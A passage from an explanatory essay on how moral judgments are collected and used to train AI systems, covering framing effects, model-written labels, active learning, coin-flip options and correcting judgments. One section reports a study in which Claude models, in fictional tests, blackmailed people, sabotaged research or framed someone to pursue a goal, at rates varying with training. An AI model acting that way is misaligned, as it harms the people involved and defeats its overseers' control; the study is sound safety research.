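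Cheung and colleagues tested the source of the two biases they had found more directly, by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version with chatbot training showed both biases, while the version with only pretraining and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, showed neither. If the model had simply absorbed omission bias from human writing, the version with only pretraining should have shown it too.

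This is the best evidence about where the biases come from, though it concerns one family of models. It can't show that people's ratings were responsible, because chatbot training normally also includes example answers. A rater might easily prefer cautious advice, and advice to do nothing often sounds cautious, but the experiment didn't test that explanation. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large study that gives some wider support for blaming the later training. For simulating people, the researchers recommended models without assistant training or models trained specially for the purpose.

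People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the same tendency in models and found the opposite. Replacing neutral answer labels with "yes" and "no" increased the answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203% in English. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* also found a negative lean in judgments of value statements. These models can't have been copying the human tendency to agree. Some of Huang's newest models do lean toward the affirmative verdict, but they didn't necessarily copy this from people, since earlier models leaned toward "no" and presumably learned from much of the same writing.

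None of these studies traces a model's shift to the wording of particular moral labels, so the claim that framing effects in labels carry over into models' judgments is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by training two copies of one model on labels for the same cases, one copy on labels collected with the "saved" wording and the other on labels collected with the "die" wording, and then testing both on new cases.

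### When models write or grade the labels

Developers increasingly use models to do work that annotators used to do. Lee and colleagues, for example, built their dataset without human participants. GPT-5 rewrote the cases, GPT-4.1 mini answered them in the roles of five kinds of moral philosopher, and Lee and colleagues kept the cases on which these roles took opposite sides. The researchers sensibly don't treat the answers as correct, but another developer could easily use such answers as training labels.

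If a developer had GPT-4o mini label 1,000 cases like these using only one version of each, then going by the table, about 470 of the labels would favor a different outcome under the other version. Asking the model again might not reveal this, because a model can give the same biased answer every time, while a person who is unsure often gives a different answer a week later. Elkins and Chun found that removing the randomness from models' answers did not make the models less sensitive to framing. Using more models may not help much either, because seven of the eight models in Lee and colleagues' main test answered "no" to both versions more often than "yes" to both.

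Training a model on its own grades can improve one kind of consistency while making another problem worse. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on its own grades of its moral arguments. After training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%. But it accepted the user's framing slightly more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%), and it was about as likely as before to side with whoever was telling the story. A developer who tested only the effect of option order would have concluded that the model's moral judgment had improved.

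Models seem to be better at grading answers to moral dilemmas than at judging the dilemmas themselves, as long as the answer takes a side. Huang let models answer in their own words and had two other models record which course each answer favored. In the 22,471 cases where both graders recorded a choice, they never recorded opposite ones. Their few disagreements were about whether the answer had made a choice.

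Elkins and Chun found a more serious case of the same weakness. Their model grader tended to record abstentions and hedged answers as agreement or disagreement, so they concluded that it could not replace human coders. Human coders also find such answers hard to classify. In the Reddit study, two people sorting models' free-form answers agreed 89% of the time on whether an answer blamed the narrator, but only 66% of the time when they also had to separate categories such as "no one at fault" and "no verdict". In a case like Sophie's, declining to rank the two children may be the most accurate answer, but it is also the kind of answer a model grader is most likely to misclassify as a choice.

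## Ways to collect and use moral judgments more reliably

People and language models both change their moral answers when only the wording changes, so developers can't solve the problem by replacing one with the other. They can, however, collect and use people's answers more carefully. Most of the remedies are simple, but each has drawbacks and addresses only part of the problem.

### Asking in two wordings, and asking again

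The obvious remedy for framing effects is to write each question in two ways that convey the same information and store the wording with every answer. Varying the wording without storing it can make things worse. If half the annotators had seen each version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem and a developer had pooled the answers, 47% would have favored the sure program. The label would have been "gamble" by a small margin, and nobody could have seen the 50-point gap between the versions from the pooled data.

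When the same person answers both versions, the developer can also show her the two side by side and ask for a final answer. *Fallible but improvable* found that this made people more consistent. Asking both versions at least doubles the number of questions, and some people will still answer them differently after seeing them together.

Repeating a question a few days later helps when people's answers are unstable. If a person gives her usual answer 86% of the time, about the average for the controversial kidney choices, the majority of three answers will match it about 95% of the time. The average across people who differ as much as that study's participants is only about 90%, because repetition helps little when someone gives each answer almost equally often. It is more accurate to record that such a person has no firm answer.

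Keeping participants is harder than paying for their answers. Keswani and colleagues paid $12 an hour in their 2025 study, so an answer that takes ten seconds costs about three cents. But of the 1,227 people who passed every attention check, only 132 finished all five sessions.

Asking someone the same question twice also doesn't settle which answer an AI system should follow if the two differ, because the answers alone can't show whether the person had a good reason to change her mind.

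### Letting a program choose the questions

Every repeated question takes the place of a new one, so developers want to learn more from fewer questions. In active learning, a program uses a person's earlier answers to choose the most informative next question. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues tested whether this works when preferences are unstable in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024).

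The researchers simulated people who mostly judged cases by a weighted sum of each case's features. One program selected the pair of cases for which the person's choice was hardest to predict with its current model. A second, Bayesian program selected the pair for which the answer was expected to be most informative. A third selected pairs at random. After up to 50 questions, the researchers checked how many of 1,000 new choices each program predicted correctly.

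While preferences stayed the same, both active programs did better than random choice. The researchers then had the simulated people change their preferences after 10, 20 or 30 questions, for example by ignoring every feature but one. With five features, the Bayesian program could do better than random choice again within 10 to 20 questions. With ten features and a late change, both active programs often did no better than random choice, or did worse, because they were still choosing questions based on answers that no longer applied.

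The Bayesian program kept its advantage when the simulated people had fixed weights and made random errors, mostly on close calls, but lost almost all of it when their weights varied from one question to the next. The kidney studies suggest that real people show some of both kinds of instability. Active learning also lost much of its advantage when the program's model of how people decide was badly wrong, for example because it left out features they cared about.

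A developer could ignore the early answers or give recent ones more weight, but first has to know what kind of instability to expect. The simulations involved no real people, so they show only what can go wrong. Real people contradict themselves most often on the pairs that are hardest to judge, so in practice active learning will probably collect more unstable answers than random choice does.

### Letting people decline to choose

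When a form offers only two answers, people who are indifferent, uncertain or facing a conflict they can't resolve still have to pick one. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people can flip a coin instead. In 15 decisions about who should get a kidney, 60 people had to pick a patient, while 62 others could also choose the coin flip.

| | Answers for the more popular patient | Answers for the other patient | Coin flips |
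|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | – |
| Could flip a coin | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

If people chose to flip a coin only when they had no preference between the patients, a developer could count each flip as half a vote for each patient. That would give the more popular patient 77% of the vote in the second group, clearly less than the 83% in the first. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the people who chose the coin would have picked the more popular patient had the coin not been available. Many people who prefer to flip a coin therefore still lean one way.

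Letting people flip a coin instead of choosing matters most when the difference between two patients is small. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most flipped a coin when they were allowed to. A system that learned only from the forced choices would treat one drink a week as a reason to let someone go without a kidney, and could apply that rule to every patient.

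In a second study, the researchers tried to work out why people flip. They wrote five models of indecision, each with a score for every patient and a threshold for flipping the coin. In the small-difference model:

probability of flipping the coin = e^λ ÷ (e^λ + e^d + e^(−d))

Here d is the difference between the two patients' scores, and λ is how readily the person flips. If λ is 1, the person flips 58% of the time when the patients have equal scores and 27% when the scores differ by 2. The researchers fitted the models to 20 answers from each of 106 people and tested them on another 20 from each.

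| The person tends to flip a coin when | People this model fitted best |
|---|---|
| The patients seem about equally deserving | 29 |
| Both patients seem very deserving | 22 |
| One patient seems much more deserving | 11 |
| Neither patient seems deserving enough | 8 |
| Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 |

A small neural network, which doesn't explain the flips, fitted another 30 people best, and two simpler models fitted the other six. The differences in fit were often small, so this is weak evidence about any one person's reasons, but better evidence that people don't all flip for the same reason. The odd result in the third row, which the researchers also found counterintuitive, may mean that their models leave something out.

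A single "cannot decide" button would therefore replace one ambiguous answer with another. Separate options for "either choice is fine", "I can't tell" and "she must do both and can't" would show more clearly what people mean, but they would also yield fewer usable choices and let people avoid thinking about the dilemma. The wording of the extra options can also influence people, as Awad and colleagues pointed out about Bigman and Gray's study, which let people choose equal treatment.

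### Keeping the full spread of answers

A majority label discards the minority, however large it is. The alternative is to store how many people gave each answer and to score a system on how well it predicts those shares. One standard penalty is:

penalty = −[p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

Here p is the share of people who choose Patient A and q is the system's prediction of that share. If 63% choose A, a system that predicts 63% has a penalty of 0.66, while one that predicts 99% has a penalty of 1.71. Under a majority label, both would count as correct.

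Language models don't reproduce this spread on their own. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave language models 14 kidney-allocation choices, 60 times each. People had gone against the majority in 17% of their answers. The models with tabulated results did so in between 0.2% and 6% of theirs, and models rarely chose to flip a coin when given that option. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now out of date. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the human spread comes mostly from differences between people, and a system that gives the same answer every time could still accurately predict how many people disagree.

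Further training on a small set of human decisions brought the models' choices closer to people's and made the models express indecision more often, but it did not fully reproduce people's pattern of uncertainty.

Measuring a spread takes many more people than finding a majority. If opinion is evenly divided, a developer needs about 385 people per question to estimate the split to within 5 percentage points. A system that has to act also needs a rule for turning the spread into a decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), which Conitzer co-wrote, recommends choosing that rule explicitly, because rules have different weaknesses. If three people rate an answer 3, 6 and 6, the average is 5. The first person can lower the average to 4 by dishonestly rating the answer 0, but the median stays at 6.

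### Reasons and trained judges

Asking people for their reasons helps when the same answer can mean different things, as it did in Kyle Thompson's interviews about "ought implies can". *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* describes a way to collect reasons on a larger scale. Annotators would justify each ranking by rating how well the ranked answers satisfy principles from a fixed list. The system would learn to judge by each principle separately and then learn how to combine them.

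Asking people for their reasons takes longer than having them click on a patient, and people don't always know what influences their choices. Sinnott-Armstrong and his colleagues have found that people are better at naming the features that matter than at saying how much weight each should have when they conflict. Stated reasons are therefore more useful for checking a model of someone's choices than for replacing it.

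Trained judges might make fewer careless mistakes and misread fewer cases. A developer could also give their answers more weight, although *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* points out that this would break the democratic rule that every vote counts equally. But philosophical training has not protected philosophers from order effects or from framing effects in the disease problem, and direct evidence on training people to label moral cases seems to be lacking. Experts can also have different values from the people a system will affect. If training is worth paying for, it should probably teach judges to look for equivalent cases and to notice when they are unsure, rather than teach them which answers are right.

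### Correcting for ignorance, confusion and bias

These remedies all take people's answers largely as given. *Moral AI: And How We Get There* (2024), a book by Jana Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Vincent Conitzer, takes a more ambitious approach. According to a summary by Ethics Unwrapped, an educational site at the University of Texas, the book combines general principles with judgments about particular cases, using kidney allocation as its example. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) had already described a similar method, which includes correcting people's judgments for ignorance, confusion and bias.

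An AI system could predict what people would say about who should receive a kidney if they were informed, rational and impartial. The idea comes from the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who thought that most Americans knew too little about the death penalty and would reject it if they knew more.

Researchers would first ask people which features of a patient should and should not count, then edit the list and check it with new participants. Next they would present choices in which the features conflict, fit a model to each person's answers, and finally make the correction.

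| Fault | How to look for it | What to predict instead |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Give people different amounts of relevant information | What they would say if they had the information |
| Confusion | Describe patients by three, six or nine features | What they would say if they were not overwhelmed |
| Bias | Ask which features should not count, and check whether they or stand-ins such as postcode still have an effect | What they would say without that influence |
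| Framing | Vary the wording and order | What they would say after seeing both versions |

A surgeon told Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg about being woken at 3 a.m. with a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney. A system trained on that surgeon's earlier judgments could offer a second opinion. If it disagreed, the surgeon would have a reason to stop and think, but would still make the decision. Sinnott-Armstrong doesn't expect such systems to be perfect. In an interview with the Templeton World Charity Foundation, he said the aim is to reduce the number of mistakes.

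The obvious objection is that someone has to decide which changes count as corrections. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* asks whether the "true" values that corrections are supposed to recover exist at all, and whether people could abuse the procedure to remove inconvenient feedback. Conitzer is an author of both works, so at least one of the proposal's supporters takes the problem seriously.

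Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg answer that they are helping people apply their own standards. Almost everyone agrees that a moral judgment shouldn't depend on ignorance or prejudice, and most of their survey participants said that race, gender and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney. If someone learns a fact, considers it relevant and changes her answer, she will usually agree that the new answer is better.

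This works well for factual mistakes and much less well for the other entries in the table. Someone who gives a feature more weight among nine features than among three may be confused or may think its importance depends on the others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit the two are hard to tell apart. Framing effects are no easier to handle, because someone who has seen both versions may still be torn. Their participants also disagreed about whether a record of violent crime should count, so removing its influence would mean taking sides in a moral disagreement.

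One response is to correct only factual errors. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes this approach, leaving moral disagreement alone, and acknowledges that even factual errors can be uncertain. Another 2026 paper, *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, considers asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs were false. It calls this a real but partial improvement, since people's existing beliefs can also distort their answers to that question.

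Asking people to approve corrections to their own judgments is a sensible safeguard, but it may not be enough. Chan, Doyle and colleagues, in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, a poster from Sinnott-Armstrong's group, gave people a random assessment of their moral outlook after 14 questions. Those told by a supposed AI that they would care more about life expectancy then favored patients with higher life expectancy. If a system tells someone what she would think on reflection, she may come to think it because she was told so, and her agreement would then seem to confirm the correction.

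### Training on principles and reasons

Developers can also rely less on labels and teach a system why some answers are better. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this at Anthropic, Claude's developer. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table gives the approximate size of each training set in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

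| Further training | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers (30 million) | 3% |
| The same, with more examples (85 million) | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own (3 million) | 1% |

In the advice data, a user asks for help with an ethical problem, such as a copyright dispute, and Claude gives a thoughtful answer. None of the examples involve an AI system tempted to misbehave, yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. Most of the benefit depended on a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and act. Without that step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%.

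The advice training also improved behavior on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test generalized much less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training, in situations very different from those it was trained on.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Improvements from the constitution documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But models trained this way still answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe.

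This is good evidence that models can learn more from examples with reasons than from examples without them. It is weaker evidence about moral labels, because Kutasov and colleagues didn't train any model on people's verdicts. Blackmail is also a morally easy case. None of the reported tests checked whether the trained models gave steadier answers when the wording changed, or what they did when two principles conflicted.

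The usual problem with principles is that they conflict. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that a list of duties like Ross's gives a computer no way to decide which duty prevails, so they use judgments about cases to settle conflicts. Someone also has to write the principles, so a company that trains on a constitution depends less on annotators' reactions and more on the judgment of whoever wrote the document.

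### One kidney choice, from question to stored label

To see how the remedies fit together, take one of the controversial pairs that Boerstler and colleagues used.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly hours able to work afterwards | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight |

In their study, 63% of answers favored Patient A, so a developer who used majority labels would store "A". A more careful developer could do the following:

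1. Ask a separate group whether each feature should count at all. If most people reject one, such as hours of work, test the pair without it too.
2. Write two versions of the question, "Who should receive the kidney?" and "Who should go without it?", and vary the order of the patients and features.
3. Offer five answers: A, B, "either would be fine", "I can't tell" and "it would be wrong to refuse either of them".
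4. Ask for the main reason.
5. Ask everyone again a week later, with the same wording for half of them and the other wording for the rest.
6. Show people who changed their answer both of their answers, and ask for a final one.

Suppose 200 people complete both sessions. The results below are invented. "A" means the person would give the kidney to Patient A, whichever wording she saw.

| Stored information | Invented result |
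|---|---|
| First answers, "receive" wording | 46 A, 22 B, 14 either, 10 can't tell, 8 wrong to refuse either |
| First answers, "go without" wording | 38 A, 28 B, 15 either, 10 can't tell, 9 wrong to refuse either |
| Changed their answer, same wording | 18 of 100 |
| Changed their answer, other wording | 24 of 100 |
| Final answers of the 42 who changed | 17 A, 10 B, 15 one of the other three |
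| Main reason of the 84 who first chose A | 61 years of life, 14 dependents, 9 weight |

Patient A is still the most common choice, but only 42% of the first answers favor A, and a third don't name a patient. With so few people, the gaps between the wordings (8 points in support for A and 6 points in changed answers) could easily be due to chance. The developer would have to pool many such questions to learn whether this change of wording matters.

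The reasons show where a correction might be justified. If the nine people who mentioned weight believe that transplants usually fail in overweight patients, the developer can give them the real figures and ask again. The developer should record the new answers next to the old ones and note what people were told, so that anyone who disagrees with the correction can undo it.

If each person spends a total of one minute on the question over the two sessions, this costs about $40 at $12 an hour, compared with 17 cents for five quick answers. Few developers would pay that for every item in a large dataset. They could ask a few people about every item in both wordings, and use the full procedure only when people disagree or the two wordings give different results.
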